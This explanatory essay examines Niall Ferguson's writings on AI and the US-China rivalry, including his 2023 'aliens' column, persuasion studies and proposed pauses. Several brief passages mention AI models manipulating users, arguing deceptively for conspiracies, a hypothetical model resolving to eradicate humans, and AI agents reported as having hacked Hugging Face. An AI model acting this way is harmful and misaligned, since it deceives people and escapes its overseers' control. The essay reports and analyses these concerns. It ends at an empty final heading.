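# Niall Ferguson's warnings about AI

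## Who Ferguson is and what he means by Cold War II

Niall Ferguson is a historian of finance and empire who has written repeatedly since 2023 about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks the gravest danger comes from the race between the United States and China to build AI, which he considers part of a larger contest he calls Cold War II. He works at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. Before that he taught at Oxford, New York University and Harvard, where, according to LSE's *Professor Niall Ferguson*, he held a chair in history from 2004 until 2016.

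His books include *The House of Rothschild*, on the banking family, *The Pity of War*, on the First World War, and *Empire*, on British rule overseas. *The Ascent of Money*, his history of finance, also became a television series. The first volume of his biography of Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state in the 1970s, ends in 1968. He is writing the second, according to the Milken Institute's 2026 speaker profile, *Niall Ferguson*. His most recent book, *Doom: The Politics of Catastrophe* (2021), is a general history of disasters.

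Ferguson also founded and runs Greenmantle, an advisory firm in New York. Part of his work is forecasting political and economic events, so it is fair to hold him to his predictions. He wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion from June 2020 to 2024. He moved to The Free Press, an American online newspaper, in June 2024, according to Knight Ayton's *Niall Ferguson*.

Ferguson's tone on AI varies. The first of his main texts on the subject, a Bloomberg column of April 2023, compared AI with an alien invasion. But in March 2025, in *The Doom Nexus* (2025), he mocked another historian, Yuval Noah Harari, as a prophet of doom whose alarm about AI rested on shallow scholarship. Eighteen months later, in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), he himself warned that AI might bring on the next financial crisis, pandemic or world war. Some pieces concern culture and learning. In *AI's great brain robbery*, he worried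 about students who let chatbots think for them, and in *The Death of History*, Ferguson and Levin worried about antisemitism spread by algorithm. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), he disputed Elon Musk's promise of limitless abundance. The fullest statement of his position is a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026).

Ferguson has worked on two projects with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He wrote the foreword to a book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the technologist Craig Mundie, which Smith's *Genesis* reviews. In October 2026 he, Schmidt and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, published an article on AI and empire. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) and Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) summarise it.

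| Date | Text | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2023 | "The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them" | Bloomberg Opinion | AI as an alien intelligence |
| 2024 | Several columns | Bloomberg Opinion | AI investment, jobs and elections |
| 19 November 2024 | Foreword to *Genesis* | Little, Brown | Kissinger's last book on AI |
| 15 March 2025 | *The Doom Nexus* | His Substack newsletter | Harari's book *Nexus* |
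| 2025 | *AI's great brain robbery* | The Times | Chatbots and universities |
| 2 June 2026 | *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* | Hoover Institution | The company race, the superpower race and arms control |
| Summer 2026 | *The Death of History*, with John-Clark Levin | The Free Press | AI, truth and antisemitism |
| 28 August 2026 | *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* | His Substack newsletter | Science fiction and abundance |
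| 23 September 2026 | *AIpocalypse Now* | His Substack newsletter | AI companies' call to slow down |
| 20 October 2026 | Article with Klaassen and Schmidt | Foreign Affairs | The United States and China as "AI empires" |

### The second cold war

Ferguson was writing about a new cold war well before ChatGPT appeared. His essay "From Trade War to Tech War to Cold War" was published in March 2019 in Chang, Auslin and Ferguson's *Strategika* issue (2019). By that December he was predicting that future historians would date the start of the new cold war to 2019. Quillette's *Will There Be a New Cold War with China* (2020) quoted this prediction in order to dispute it.

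In *America and China Are Entering the Dark Forest*, published in July 2020, Ferguson wrote that the conflict began in early 2018 as a quarrel over tariffs and stolen intellectual property. By the end of that year it had grown into a struggle over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications networks, and an ideological confrontation over the Uighurs and Hong Kong, while old frictions over Taiwan and the South China Sea got worse. He put the deeper cause in 2012, when Xi Jinping became general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and, on Ferguson's reading, decided that China no longer needed to hide its ambition. He saw Donald Trump's election as an American reaction to that challenge. This was a large revision of his earlier view, since in 2007 he and the economist Moritz Schularick had coined "Chimerica" to describe the financial symbiosis of the two countries.

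Ferguson described the similarities to the first Cold War most clearly in a Hoover Institution interview in May 2023. In his account, two powers are far ahead of all others in technology, and they compete for the loyalty of poorer countries. A Marxist-Leninist party rules one of them, and he believes its leaders mean what they say about a coming collision with the West. He recalled seeing a map of which governments had accepted Huawei's equipment, refused it or hedged, and recognising the old blocs and the non-aligned states.

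Ferguson sees Ukraine as the Korea of Cold War II, the hot war that makes Americans notice the cold one. He used the comparison to forecast a year of fierce fighting, then attrition and stalemate, and finally an armistice but no peace settlement. The attrition came, but in June 2026, when the war had lasted over a year longer than the Korean War, he was still describing deaths at the front as ongoing.

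China differs from the Soviet Union first in the size of its economy. Ferguson said in the interview that China's economy, adjusted for purchasing power, overtook that of the United States in 2014, while the Soviet economy never exceeded 44% of the American one. He therefore doesn't expect the second Cold War to last four decades, as the first did, and doesn't assume the United States will win.

The other great difference is economic interdependence. The United States traded little with the Soviet Union, so shutting it out cost Americans little. China is a supplier, a market and a creditor. Ferguson has drawn two lessons from this, which can both be true but favor opposing policies. In *How Biden and Xi Can Keep the New Cold War from Turning Hot* (November 2020), he noted that Trump's tariffs had done nothing to shrink the trade deficit with China, and treated interdependence as a reason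 for détente, a deliberate easing of tension between countries that remain rivals. In 2023 he instead stressed how much an open American society lets Chinese agents learn, in person and electronically.

His attitude to the rivalry had also shifted. In July 2020 he called it inevitable and desirable, because it had jolted Americans into competing seriously in AI, quantum computing and other technologies. AI was then just one of the technologies he listed. Four months later he saw no good reason to endure decades of brinkmanship before détente, though he insisted that Washington should make no concessions without getting something in return.

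### Taiwan and the Soviet part

Ferguson expects the most dangerous moment to come over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. For about half a century, American policy was "strategic ambiguity", under which Washington accepted the fiction of one China but reserved the right to respond to force. In the 2023 interview he argued that both sides were abandoning this arrangement. American politicians had moved towards openly committing to defend the island, younger Taiwanese felt little tie to the mainland, and Xi saw unification as the crowning achievement of his career. Taiwan also makes the world's most advanced chips.

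Ferguson wrote in Bloomberg that if the United States failed to defend Taiwan, the result would be "an American Suez". He was referring to 1956, when Britain's failure to hold the Suez Canal exposed the end of its power, and he expected a run on the dollar to follow an American failure. He thought a Taiwan crisis was highly likely before 2030 and has not withdrawn the forecast. In June 2026 he judged that a crisis was much closer than most experts assumed.

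Ferguson's model for a crisis over Taiwan is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, with the roles reversed. John F. Kennedy put a naval blockade around Cuba, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to choose between sending ships through it and backing down. Around Taiwan, China would impose the blockade and the American president would face Khrushchev's choice. Ferguson presented the same reversal to a London audience on 7 November 2023, in the slides for LSE's *Cold War II or World War III*.

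Twelve days later, on 19 November 2023, Ferguson used the Soviet comparison in a second way, to describe the United States. His Bloomberg column *In Cold War II, the US Risks Playing the Soviet Role* came out four days after Joe Biden and Xi met in California. According to the summary in The American Spectator's *Niall Ferguson*, he wrote of a "late Soviet America" with a deficit of about 7% of national income and annualised interest payments above $1 trillion, more than it was spending on defence, while China was building 46% of the world's ships. He argued that time, which had favoured the United States in the first Cold War, might now favour its opponent.

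He has since turned the point about interest into "Ferguson's Law", the rule that a great power spending more on interest than on defence will not stay great for long. According to figures Huxiu reports from the October 2026 article, the United States crossed that line in 2024, spending about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence.

The naval half of this argument is much stronger than the fiscal half. The Soviet Union never issued the world's reserve currency, and Ferguson himself counts issuing it among the main benefits of American power. A country with heavy debt in a currency that foreigners still want to hold looks more like Britain before Suez than the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Ferguson pressed the Soviet comparison further in his first Free Press column, "We're All Soviets Now", and The UnPopulist's *Niall Ferguson* accused him of wildly exaggerating American decline.

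### A historian's objection

Philip Zelikow, a historian who takes the rivalry just as seriously, has made a more careful complaint. In *Confronting Another Axis* (2024), he objected to interpreting China's talk of peaceful coexistence by analogy with the détente of the early 1970s. Khrushchev used the same phrase in the late 1950s, and a sharper confrontation followed. Zelikow also feared that past success encourages wishful thinking in the United States, whose circumstances and capabilities have changed.

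Ferguson generally defends the comparison by pointing out that the two world wars were not identical either, yet nobody disputes their names. This answers objections to the label, and Hal Brands, another historian of the Cold War, agrees in an interview with Noahpinion that this is a cold war, though not *the* Cold War. But Ferguson's defence does not address Zelikow's point, which is about what can be inferred from the similarity.

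Ferguson had already published his best reply to this in a November 2020 column. He conceded there that a superpower under a Communist Party does not value coexistence for its own sake, and that Moscow signed the 1972 arms agreement for tactical reasons, under pressure from the American opening to China. He still wanted détente as a way to lower the risk of war. He and Zelikow are close on the timing, since Ferguson too places the present somewhere in the 1950s, with the equivalent of the Cuban crisis still ahead. But Ferguson thinks Washington and Beijing can skip to the 1970s, and Zelikow's argument is stronger on this point. In the first Cold War, the treaties that limited nuclear weapons came after the scare of 1962, so Ferguson needs some further reason why Beijing would settle earlier this time.

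### Applied history and a test for analogies

Ferguson's method is called applied history, which means using serious study of the past to understand present problems. Andrew Roberts put roughly this definition to him in the Hoover Institution's *Sir Niall Ferguson Time Knight* (2025). *Applied History*, an outline of the field, recalls that in 2016 Ferguson and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison proposed in the Atlantic that the White House set up a council of historians. Since autumn 2019 he has led the Applied History Working Group at the Hoover Institution, which produces historical research with policy recommendations.

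Historical analogy does not settle much by itself. At a conference in 2020, Allison compared the US-China rivalry to that between the eleventh-century Song emperors of China and the Liao kingdom on their northern border, who were both enemies and partners. Schmidt, who was not yet persuaded by the idea of Cold War II, preferred the example of Samsung and Apple. Ferguson answered that the Chinese Communist Party was neither Samsung nor the Liao, and that the Chinese knew this was a cold war because they had started it. His evidence included the fact that Chinese delegates at conferences had not contradicted him. He also cited Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations that cannot trust one another must shoot first, though a popular novel is weak evidence of what a government intends.

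A historical analogy is an inference that what followed one situation may follow another because the two are alike in some ways. Checking one means identifying the similarities and differences, then determining whether the conclusion depends on the similarities at all. Sometimes the conclusion would hold without the history, which then illustrates it. When the conclusion does depend on the similarities, any difference that affects the cause of the earlier outcome can undermine it.

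The Cuban crisis and a possible Taiwan crisis both involve nuclear powers on either side and an island close to the power blockading it. The differences are considerable. Washington never claimed Cuba as American territory, the two rivals of 1962 barely traded, and no global industry relied on Cuban factories. These differences don't affect Ferguson's warning that the side trying to get through a blockade carries the burden of escalation, because it follows from where the ships would be. Zelikow reaches a similar worry about Taiwan without the détente analogy. But the hope that such a crisis would end in a bargain, as in 1962, depends entirely on the precedent, and Ferguson himself attributes that outcome to luck. In his account, a Soviet submarine commander ordered the firing of a nuclear torpedo, and a superior officer who happened to be aboard overruled him.

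### Kissinger on AI

Kissinger was a source of ideas for Ferguson as well as the subject of his biography. In November 2019 he told Ferguson in Beijing that the United States and China were "in the foothills of a Cold War", and by 2022 he was calling the new one more dangerous than the first. In his nineties he also took up the subject of AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he warned in a 2018 Atlantic essay of machines whose decisions people could neither understand nor control. Kissinger compared humanity's position with that of the Incas before the Spanish, an image similar to the aliens in Ferguson's 2023 column. In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher asked whether a program that learns something no human can follow adds to knowledge or puts it out of reach. Ferguson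 reviewed that book for the Times Literary Supplement.

Ferguson also took from Kissinger the habit of treating AI as a matter of strategy. The June 2026 paper opens with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, the 1957 book in which Kissinger argued that a threat of all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be believed. Ferguson wants an equivalent for AI, and modeled his paper's title on Kissinger's. He also adopted the proposal Kissinger made in the last year of his life, that Washington and Beijing negotiate limits on AI as they would on weapons.

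## The April 2023 column: AI as an alien intelligence

Ferguson's column appeared less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful large language model (LLM). LLMs learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Two proposals to halt work on such systems had just come out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, wrote in Time that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted a complete, worldwide moratorium. An open letter signed by Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 15,000 others asked for only a six-month pause on models more powerful than the current best.

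In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, Ferguson (2023) shared the worry but expected neither proposal to work. He thought both came from the same fear that superhuman AI would arrive before any international rules. The only real difference he saw was that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could devise such rules in six months, and Ferguson agreed with him. This understates the gap, because Yudkowsky feared a machine indifferent to all sentient life, and a treaty would not change that indifference.

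### The weapons analogy

Ferguson first considered nuclear and biological weapons, two earlier fields in which people knew almost from the start that research could end in mass death. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and the superpowers eventually cut their arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets never stopped their research. Ferguson concluded that if AI is as dangerous as these weapons, a six-month pause would achieve little, and that a full freeze had about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan.

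Few people would expect governments to agree on global rules for anything in six months, so that point hardly needs the nuclear history. The prediction about a freeze does depend on the precedent, and the analogy holds up fairly well. The Baruch Plan failed because one of two hostile powers refused it, and a worldwide freeze on AI would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. But the history is less bleak than Ferguson made it sound. Few countries acquired nuclear weapons, and the arsenals did shrink, though it took decades. In 2023 he mentioned this mainly to show how little diplomacy had achieved, but he relies on it in his later proposal for arms control.

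He conceded that AI differs from nuclear weapons in one large way, because private companies do most AI research. Citing Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, he put global private investment in AI at $92 billion in 2022, more than half of it in the United States. Companies had produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities three. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote. Investors who expect a return will certainly resist a halt, and AI, unlike the bomb, has millions of satisfied customers. But the concentration of investment in his figures could also make a halt easier to impose. If more than half of the money was in the United States, the US government had legal authority over more than half of the activity, while no government had such authority over both nuclear programmes of the 1940s.

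Ferguson then turned to Yudkowsky's critics. Matt Parlmer, who founded a machine-tool firm, said that shutting down research would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the Atlantic, described making a children's book with AI and urged his staff to experiment. The economist Tyler Cowen, a fellow Bloomberg columnist, asked what a six-month suspension of social media in 2006 would have taught anyone, given that people still argue about its effects. He also asked why Chinese companies would stop if American ones did. Ferguson called Cowen "more pragmatic" and did not answer him, perhaps because Cowen's doubts about a short pause were close to his own.

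He was harder on his friend Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, who had written a book on AI with GPT-4, which supplied about half the text. Ferguson summed up Hoffman's position as a request for trust, on the grounds that if responsible developers are restrained, bad ones will build the dangerous machine. He objected that nearly all of AI's defenders were heavily invested in it, and that most of them admitted some risk. He said he was disinterested himself, because he had no AI investments and didn't fear for his living, since no machine could write a better biography of Kissinger than he could. Hoffman's stake is a good reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it. The argument is also close to Cowen's question about China, which Ferguson had just called pragmatic.

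### Aliens and triffids

Ferguson acknowledged that most AI is beneficial, citing AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that had worked out the structures of around 200 million proteins. He was concerned about LLMs and the commercial race to build them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit because its founders thought the technology dangerous. But the computing power cost too much for a charity, so its chief executive, Sam Altman, created a for-profit arm and sold a large stake to Microsoft. Dario Amodei left to found a rival, Anthropic, with Google's backing. Ferguson observed that Altman was now in a race, though Altman still said he wanted to avoid one.

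Ferguson quoted the scientist Stephen Wolfram's explanation that ChatGPT repeatedly chooses a next word and adds it, which makes an LLM look harmless. But a study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues had reported near-human performance in mathematics, law, medicine and other fields, and Ferguson decided that the model was much cleverer than he was. The more he read, the more it seemed to him an "inhuman intelligence" that people had trained to sound human. The column's title refers to this idea that the aliens are being built by people, not arriving from space.

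For the behaviour of aliens he went to Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest*, the novel he had already used to interpret Chinese intentions. He listed three axioms from it:

1. Survival is the first need of every civilisation.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. "Chains of suspicion", together with the chance of a "technological explosion", leave only the law of the jungle.

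The third explains why Liu's civilisations attack first. Neither side can be sure what the other believes about it, and the weaker one might overtake the stronger at any moment, so waiting is risky even for the stronger.

Some of this applies to AI. Developers cannot read a model's intentions directly from its behaviour, and its abilities may grow faster than they expect. Most of the rest does not apply, because Liu's aliens evolved far away and humans did not shape what they want. Developers choose an LLM's training data, decide which behaviour to reward, test and retrain the model, and run it on machines they own. An LLM also does not start with a need to survive. It might come to protect itself as a means to some other goal, but that is a separate argument, and Liu takes the need to survive as an axiom.

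The analogy also clashes with the first half of the column. If the aliens must destroy humanity unless humanity is quick to destroy them, the sensible policy is to stop building them at once, as Yudkowsky proposes. Ferguson had just compared that proposal to the Baruch Plan.

John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951) suits Ferguson's purpose better. The triffids are carnivorous plants, engineered by Soviet scientists and farmed for vegetable oil. They are a manageable nuisance until rays from satellites blind most of humanity. Wyndham's narrator reflects that people benefited from the plants "as long as the conditions were to their disadvantage". Humans make something dangerous, profit from it, grow used to it, and lose control when circumstances change, even though the plants have no malice. The same could happen with AI. But the novel needs a separate catastrophe to give the plants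 the advantage, and Ferguson named no equivalent for AI.

Neither book can do what Ferguson asks of history. The Baruch Plan actually failed, so one can ask whether the causes of its failure are present again, whereas the triffids win because Wyndham decided that they should. Ferguson had defended this use of novels during the pandemic, writing in *Science fiction’s curious ability to predict the future* that the probabilities people attach to future disasters are all made up. If so, fiction may help a reader imagine a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is.

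### Three separate dangers

Ferguson conflates three dangers in the column that call for different remedies. One is an AI that turns on its makers. His example is a model that reads everything ever written about climate change and concludes that the solution is to eradicate *Homo sapiens*, which would also save energy for its successors. He had used a similar example in *Doom*, but there people instructed the machine to halt climate change and it chose a monstrous method. That version is more plausible because it follows the familiar pattern of a badly specified goal. In the column, the model acquires a goal merely from reading that a problem exists, even though the same texts contain at least as much disapproval of mass murder.

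Ferguson also warned of AI that manipulates its users. He expected AI to harm people "by using its power to mimic us", driving individuals insane and societies into civil war. He cited a Belgian father of two who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about his climate fears, and a remark by his Hoover colleague Manny Rincon-Cruz that LLMs manipulate people rather than atoms or bits.

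The remaining danger is misuse by other people. When Hoffman asked GPT-4 for the worst effects of LLMs on culture, it listed, besides unemployed writers, bland, repetitive content and deliberate deception. Ferguson thought deception was by far the bigger problem, and was astonished that Hoffman had written a whole book without seriously considering how AI would affect American politics. He ended by predicting deepfakes in the 2024 election.

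Ferguson's conclusion rests on manipulation and misuse. He sees less risk that GPT-5 will "decide" to wipe people out than that people will tear themselves apart with it. This treats the LLM as a weapon in human hands rather than the alien of the title. The distinction affects policy, because making a model perfectly obedient would address the danger in the climate example but would not stop a propagandist from using it.

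### What the persuasion experiments found

There was little evidence on how well LLMs change minds when Ferguson wrote, but there is now a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

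| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while the canvassers increased it by less than 7 pence.

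Ferguson was therefore right, and early, in saying that LLMs would be formidable persuaders, but he seems to have been wrong about why. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI that had to write messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over the best debaters vanished. Participants found this slower AI more human-like than the unrestricted one, yet it persuaded them less. The advantage appears to come from volume and to have little to do with mimicry. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slower one made about 12.

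The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people whom the researchers could reach again five to ten months later. And participants in an experiment have agreed to hear an argument, which chatbot users usually have not. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a test closer to what Ferguson feared. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

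This result weakens the idea that AI could subtly influence its users until society breaks apart. It doesn't bear on Ferguson's Belgian case, because an average shift in opinion on economic policy doesn't measure rare and severe harm to a vulnerable person.

Ferguson's worry was closer to manipulation than to persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is clear in principle, but people talking to an AI are poor at applying it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

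Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deception directly. They had LLMs that were allowed to lie argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. But telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracy, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy. So a good part of the danger depends on developers' choices.

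So misuse is the best supported of Ferguson's fears, at least in laboratory studies, but there is little evidence for it outside them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems. If they persuaded people as well in the world as they do in studies, we should see the results, but Tadepalli finds none. Covert campaigns are hard to observe, so this absence is weak evidence, but it does not fit a society heading for civil war.

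### Pauses in practice

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 letter, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and then public attention moved on. No pause followed, as Ferguson had expected.

Three years later, the idea returned from inside the industry when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote after OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In a commentary on the essay, also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) reports that Amodei feared a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Downes also quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only change "who the front-runner is".

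Anthropic nevertheless acted first. On 30 November 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about a twentieth of the training delay, which supports Ferguson's low opinion of short pauses.

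It is a limited test, however, because the delay affects one training run at one company, which is continuing its smaller-scale research, while the 2023 letter asked every developer to stop for six months. A figure for lost capability also does not address Ferguson's objection that six months was too short to build an international framework. How people use the time is what matters for that objection, and Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators inside each company and common safety standards are at least a start on such a framework. Amodei also suspended the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The forecast does not cover this measure, which addresses the danger Ferguson took most seriously in 2023.

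### From Harari to "AIpocalypse Now"

In his March 2025 review of Harari's *Nexus*, Ferguson complained that "the doom-mongering, not the history" sold Harari's books. He described Harari warning about climate change in one book and information technology in the next, with less history each time. The complaint is about scholarship and salesmanship, so it doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 column. But it is awkward coming from Ferguson, whose most recent book was called *Doom* and whose own warning had rested on two novels and a single suicide.

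Ferguson returned to science fiction in his August 2026 column. Musk had told The Economist that AI would make the economy so productive that work would become optional and money unnecessary. He credited the idea to Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent superintelligent "Minds" look after a leisured humanity. Ferguson wrote that this world depends on AI producing limitless abundance and having the same priorities as humans, and he found both assumptions very unlikely. He also wrote that no earlier invention, from fire to the internet, had the potential to replace humans altogether. He used fiction more carefully here than in 2023, when he had used it to make a danger vivid, because he now drew out the assumptions behind someone else's prediction and questioned each of them.

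In September, Ferguson responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace with "AIpocalypse Now". He called it a "nonrational decision", arguing that rational decisions become impossible once everybody is talking about a subject. He was suspicious of how quickly Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed. He also made fun of Anthropic's staff for predicting extinction, which he said was how they used to raise money. He distrusted the pessimists because they were invested in AI, the same reason he had distrusted the optimists in 2023.

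To show how large the risk might be, Ferguson asked five chatbots for the probability that AI would kill all humans within ten years. Grok answered about 2%, Kimi 1 to 5%, Claude well under 5% and ChatGPT about 10%. Gemini gave no figure of its own but cited researchers' estimates ranging from near zero to above 50%. Ferguson misread these answers when he reported that the models put the probability between below 10% and above 50%, since none of the five gave an estimate of its own above 10%. The exercise was also strange because he had called all such probabilities made up.

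Ferguson has consistently doubted that pauses work and refused to believe that AI will turn out well by itself. His attitude to other people's alarm has been inconsistent. In a September 2026 column, he called slowing down nonrational, then asked whether anyone would do something with so high a chance of killing them within ten years, which is an argument for slowing down.

The larger change is in what he fears. In 2023 he quoted with approval the remark that LLMs do not manipulate bits. By August 2026 he was imagining a model that runs amok and empties the accounts of a medium-sized bank, or escalates a cyberwar between the superpowers into a world war. In September he told his readers to disregard the prophets at Anthropic and look at what the models had recently done "in pursuit of any objective". He had played down the danger of an AI doing harm on its own account in 2023, but he could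 now cite incidents of it instead of novels.

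## The 2024 columns: investment, jobs and elections

A year after the aliens column, Ferguson turned from whether AI would destroy humanity to what it would do to markets and jobs. On 24 March 2024 Bloomberg published his column *Is AI Smart Enough to Answer These 6 Questions?*, which BQ Prime also ran as *Resistance Is Futile, But Maybe Not With AI*. He asked whether computing would keep getting cheaper, who would profit, whether investors were in a bubble, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, what would happen to jobs, and whether people would resist. He answered mostly from the history of earlier technologies, because he believed that technical breakthroughs don't make history obsolete.

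### Cheaper computing and who profits

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years, and the prediction became known as Moore's Law. Ferguson thought it was part of a longer trend. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, when Herman Hollerith's machines used punch cards. He assumed that a new technology would take over when silicon reached its limits, and advised readers not to bet against Moore's Law.

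The computation used to train the best models was doubling in less than six months. Ferguson argued that this growth had to slow towards Moore's Law, or training would cost more than anyone could earn from the results. In June 2026 he suggested a faster version of Moore's Law for AI, in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 12 to 16 months. That is still much slower than the growth in training computation he had described.

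Ferguson expected the chip designer Nvidia and its manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, to profit first. He thought OpenAI would make money too, but it faced closer competition than Nvidia did. Open-source systems such as LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna were not far behind, and he thought many users would settle for slightly worse free models, leaving professionals to pay for the best.

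### The bubble

New technologies have often produced stock-market bubbles, and Ferguson noticed companies adding "AI" to their pitches as others had added "dot-com" in the 1990s. He compared Nvidia with Cisco, which made routers for the early internet, but conceded that Nvidia's sales and margins were more impressive. He expected trouble from competition, because high profits attract rivals who drive down margins, and share prices that assumed high margins are then no longer justified. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Intel were already designing AI chips.

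He also doubted that revenue could justify the investment. Altman was talking about $7 trillion for chip factories and power generation, as much as the Biden administration proposed to spend on the entire federal government in 2025. Amazon's chief executive called near-term revenue from AI "relatively small", and Salesforce expected AI to make no material contribution to its growth that year. Ferguson read these remarks as "the first signs of a hype cycle passing its peak".

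Ferguson was wrong about the peak, and by June 2026 he was assuming that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, borrowing a rising share of it. A 10% return on $9 trillion would be $900 billion of profit a year after energy and depreciation, which he said would require $2.7 trillion of revenue. That revenue figure assumes that the companies keep a third of their revenue as profit. With the same return and margin, investing $4 trillion, the low end of his range, would require $1.2 trillion of revenue, less than half as much.

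Ferguson called the larger target "to say the least, ambitious". He warned that Americans hold so much of their wealth in technology shares that a major fall in the market could cause a recession. He gave no date for a crash, so his forecast can't be refuted and is of little use to an investor.

### The arithmetic of AGI

Ferguson uses AGI to mean a system that matches generally educated humans at all cognitive tasks. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would arrive in 2029. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the expected date for a weak form of AGI had moved from 2042 to 2026 in just over two years. The forecasters expected it to take another 28 months to reach superintelligence, which would outdo even the best humans at every cognitive task.

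Ferguson then tried to show that errors about the computing power required would hardly affect the date. He suggested that a model might need 100 trillion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, to compete with a human brain, and he put GPT-4 at about one trillion. If the true requirement is *k* times larger than expected, and model size doubles every *T* months, the delay is *T* × log₂ *k* months. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings and a factor of a hundred is about 6.6. If model size doubles every six months, the delays are about 20 and 40 months. Ferguson's figures of 19 months and three years are slightly too low.

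The trouble is the six months. Earlier in the same column he had said that this pace could not last.

| Doubling time | Delay if the estimate is 10 times too low | Delay if it is 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Ferguson's assumption) | 20 months | 40 months |
| 9 months (a slower pace, for comparison) | 30 months | 60 months |
| 24 months (Moore's Law) | 80 months | 159 months |

The nine-month row shows how sensitive the result is to a modest slowdown. The bottom row weakens the argument more, because it uses the pace to which Ferguson himself said growth must converge. At that pace, a hundredfold error would mean a delay of more than 13 years.

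His estimate for the brain is a hundred times the size of GPT-4. Counting from the date of the column, models would reach that size in mid-2027 if they doubled every six months, in early 2029 if they doubled every nine months and in 2037 under Moore's Law. Advances in method could bring AGI sooner than these dates. Ferguson mentioned that Google's PaLM had mastered chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, and that people had considered this a key obstacle. In June 2026 he still treated AGI as something the United States had yet to reach.

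### Jobs and the horse

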